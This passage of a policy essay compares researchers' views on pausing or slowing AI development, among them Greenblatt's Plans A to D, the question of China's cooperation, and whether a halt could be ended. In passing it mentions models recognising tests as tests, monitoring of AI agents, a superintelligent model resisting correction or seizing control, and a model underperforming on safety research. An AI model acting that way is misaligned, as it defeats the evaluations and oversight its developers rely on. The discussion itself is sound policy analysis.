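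In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants from legislators, but he sees no argument for Amodei's claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He also sees no account of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and stop. This gap is serious because Anthropic would have to rely on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

Mowshowitz also wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If China is his only real objection, a treaty that China obeyed would remove it, but no treaty would change his mind if he thinks the benefits of AI are reason enough to continue. In June, Anthropic showed interest in a coordinated pause, which makes the question harder to avoid.

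The race to the top has succeeded at least once, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising evaluators the same level of access as an employee. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has fully kept it, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

### Restraint and technical work together

Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, is more open to restraint than Amodei. Some people oppose slowing down even though they admit that humanity might survive only by doing so. Carlsmith says that if survival does require slowing down, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but he accepts that the available ways of slowing down may do more harm than good, even while a large risk from AI remains.

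He wants technical work to continue on a large scale even if alignment proves difficult. Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he hopes AI systems will do most of the work. The first task is to make those systems safe, and they would still need time to do the research. MIRI's change of direction in 2024 came close to the campaign-only strategy he rejects.

Some campaigners think Carlsmith's job at Anthropic disqualifies him. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, called him a "sellout" in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She says nobody can work at Anthropic and be serious about safety. His job is a reason to look closely at claims that suit the company, such as the value of technical research. But it doesn't explain well why he supports a neutral regulator, since Anthropic would bear the cost of complying with its rules.

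Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the mix depend on politics. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he describes four levels of political will:

- **Plan A:** Governments reach a strong international agreement, slow development for perhaps 10 years and invest heavily in safety.
- **Plan B:** The US government makes a longer lead over other countries a top priority, which gives companies one to three years to reduce the risk of misalignment.
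- **Plan C:** Governments do little, but the leading company spends much of its own lead on safety, which gives it some months.
- **Plan D:** The leading company is unwilling to do even that, and a few dozen worried employees at most do what they can with few resources.

A researcher preparing for Plan A can start projects that take years, while one preparing for Plan D needs safeguards that take few resources and that a company in a hurry will accept, such as monitoring its own AI agents. Greenblatt thought low political will was more likely than high, so for him supporting a treaty is no reason to neglect these safeguards.

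Anthropic's six-week delay seems to fall between the last two plans. If the company's lead over Chinese companies is 6–12 months, six weeks would use up at most 12–23% of it. The actual share is probably much smaller, because research continues in the meantime and Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Grace has taken a firmer position since 2022. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much. Her colleagues worry about passing slightly wrong regulations, but she argues that a badly designed rule often just slows things down by accident, which does little harm compared with losing control. She also thinks involving the public is fairly safe, while Carlsmith is more worried that a badly handled campaign for restraint could cause a backlash.

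The table compares the six positions. The last column is partly inference, since not all of them state what would change their advice.

| Who | What they would slow | For how long | What technical work is for | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training above a low limit, and research towards superintelligence, worldwide | Until development can go ahead safely | Learning enough to end the halt; unlikely to succeed without one | A reliable way to align superintelligence |
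| AI Futures Project | American AI research first, then everyone's by agreement | Many years | Reaching high confidence before anyone builds superintelligence | A Chinese government set on racing |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Growth in capabilities, and the use of new models to build better ones | An extra year or two in total | Making each new model safe enough to continue | Evidence that nobody can build AI safely |
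| Carlsmith (Anthropic) | Any development that outruns safety | As long as safety requires, if the side effects allow | Making AI systems that can safely do alignment research | Restraint that concentrates power or helps authoritarian states |
| Greenblatt (Redwood Research) | Whatever political will allows | From about 10 years down to almost nothing | Long projects under Plan A, cheap safeguards under Plan D | A change in political will |
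| Grace (AI Impacts) | Dangerous AI, soon | Until people are confident it is safe | A complement to slowing down, which also protects rivals | Strong evidence that a halt would never end |

### How hard is alignment?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI models. He expects getting the risk very low to take many years of slower development.

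They may disagree less about the speed of research than these statements suggest, because they are describing different goals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each extra year of research halves it. Two years would cut the risk greatly, to 10%, but getting it below 1% would take more than five. Someone willing to go ahead at 10% and someone who insists on 1% would choose very different delays even if they agreed on every fact about alignment.

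But Amodei also says that good choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland thinks he implies that a slowdown in one country would be enough. Here Amodei and MIRI do disagree. Researchers can measure how often a model breaks rules in a test, and those results have been improving. Nobody can yet measure how likely a superintelligent model would be to seize control, so each side can read the same results as consistent with its own expectations. MIRI can say that the tests cover only models too weak to resist correction, while Amodei can point out that careful training has already reduced misbehaviour.

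### Does safety research need stronger models?

Belrose opposed a pause in 2023 partly because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from. Amodei agrees about 2023 but thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and this is his main argument for slowing down. It would also support a complete stop, as long as researchers could keep studying the models they already had. Amodei opposes a stop because of China, the lost benefits and his confidence in careful development, and none of these reasons depends on researchers lacking models to study.

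A complete stop would have a bigger downside if safety researchers need help from stronger AI. Carlsmith's hopes depend on automated alignment research, and the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment beat human ideas on failures that were easy to measure. But Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous", and Mowshowitz mentions a November finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If new models improve faster at building AI than at making it safe, waiting for a better assistant could leave safety further behind.

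Stephen Casper, who will soon join Harvard as a professor of public policy, supports a pause, but he says in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would also like to halt work on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about extinction but fears a few companies having extremely powerful AI. Making AI obey its company does nothing to reduce that danger and could make it worse. People who mainly fear an AI that obeys nobody have much more reason to want alignment research.

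### Would China agree?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a problem for his own plan, because a country that slows down alone can gain only as much extra time as it has lead, however gently it slows. If two countries are progressing at the same speed and the one that is 12 months ahead halves its speed, the other catches up after 24 months. In that time the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress, so it has gained 12 extra months.

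On these figures, the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead or more. He can get it only if China slows down too or its companies fall further behind, and he supports export controls on chips to widen the gap. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when measured by China's ability to push the frontier forward by itself. Lifland wants many years, which is longer than any plausible lead, so his plan needs an agreement.

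These researchers disagree about how to reach an international agreement. MIRI assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other and focuses on verification. Lifland hopes that an American pause would itself persuade China. Amodei treats global coordination as his last and hardest step, but he welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September.

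Grace has long complained that Americans discuss this as though only they could act. She argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so. Her argument depends on the American government wanting a slowdown, but in September 2026 Trump said he wanted to stay ahead.

### Could a halt be ended?

People who would otherwise accept a halt may fear that it would last forever. Grace finds this fear hard to understand. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will not forget about it, and she compares the worry to a burning man refusing water in case he can never get warm again.

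In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that a halt would be very hard to reverse. In the short run, AI progress depends on huge investment, which depends on market sentiment. If a pause frightened investors away, only the steady improvement of chips would still drive progress. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

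Losing the investors would not by itself make the halt permanent. If the computing power available for a given sum doubled every two years, it would grow tenfold in less than seven years without any extra investment. Companies would also still own the chips they had bought. The loss of investment is a better reason to expect a long delay than a permanent halt.

Grace's examples give some support to her opponents. To show that restraint is possible, she points out in her 2022 essay that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, but a ban on something potentially very valuable did last for about 30 years. She also notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to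 turn it into a drug until 1939.

In both cases people eventually resumed the work, which fits Grace's view that a halt would end. But a 30-year halt would be very long for people who need the medicines AI might produce, though perhaps reasonable to those who care most about humanity's distant future. How long a halt lasted would also depend on who had to agree that AI was safe. MIRI and the AI Futures Project would wait for much stronger evidence than anyone has today. A government that wanted to lift a halt would face the same disputes over risk that Lifland expects when authorities block a model.
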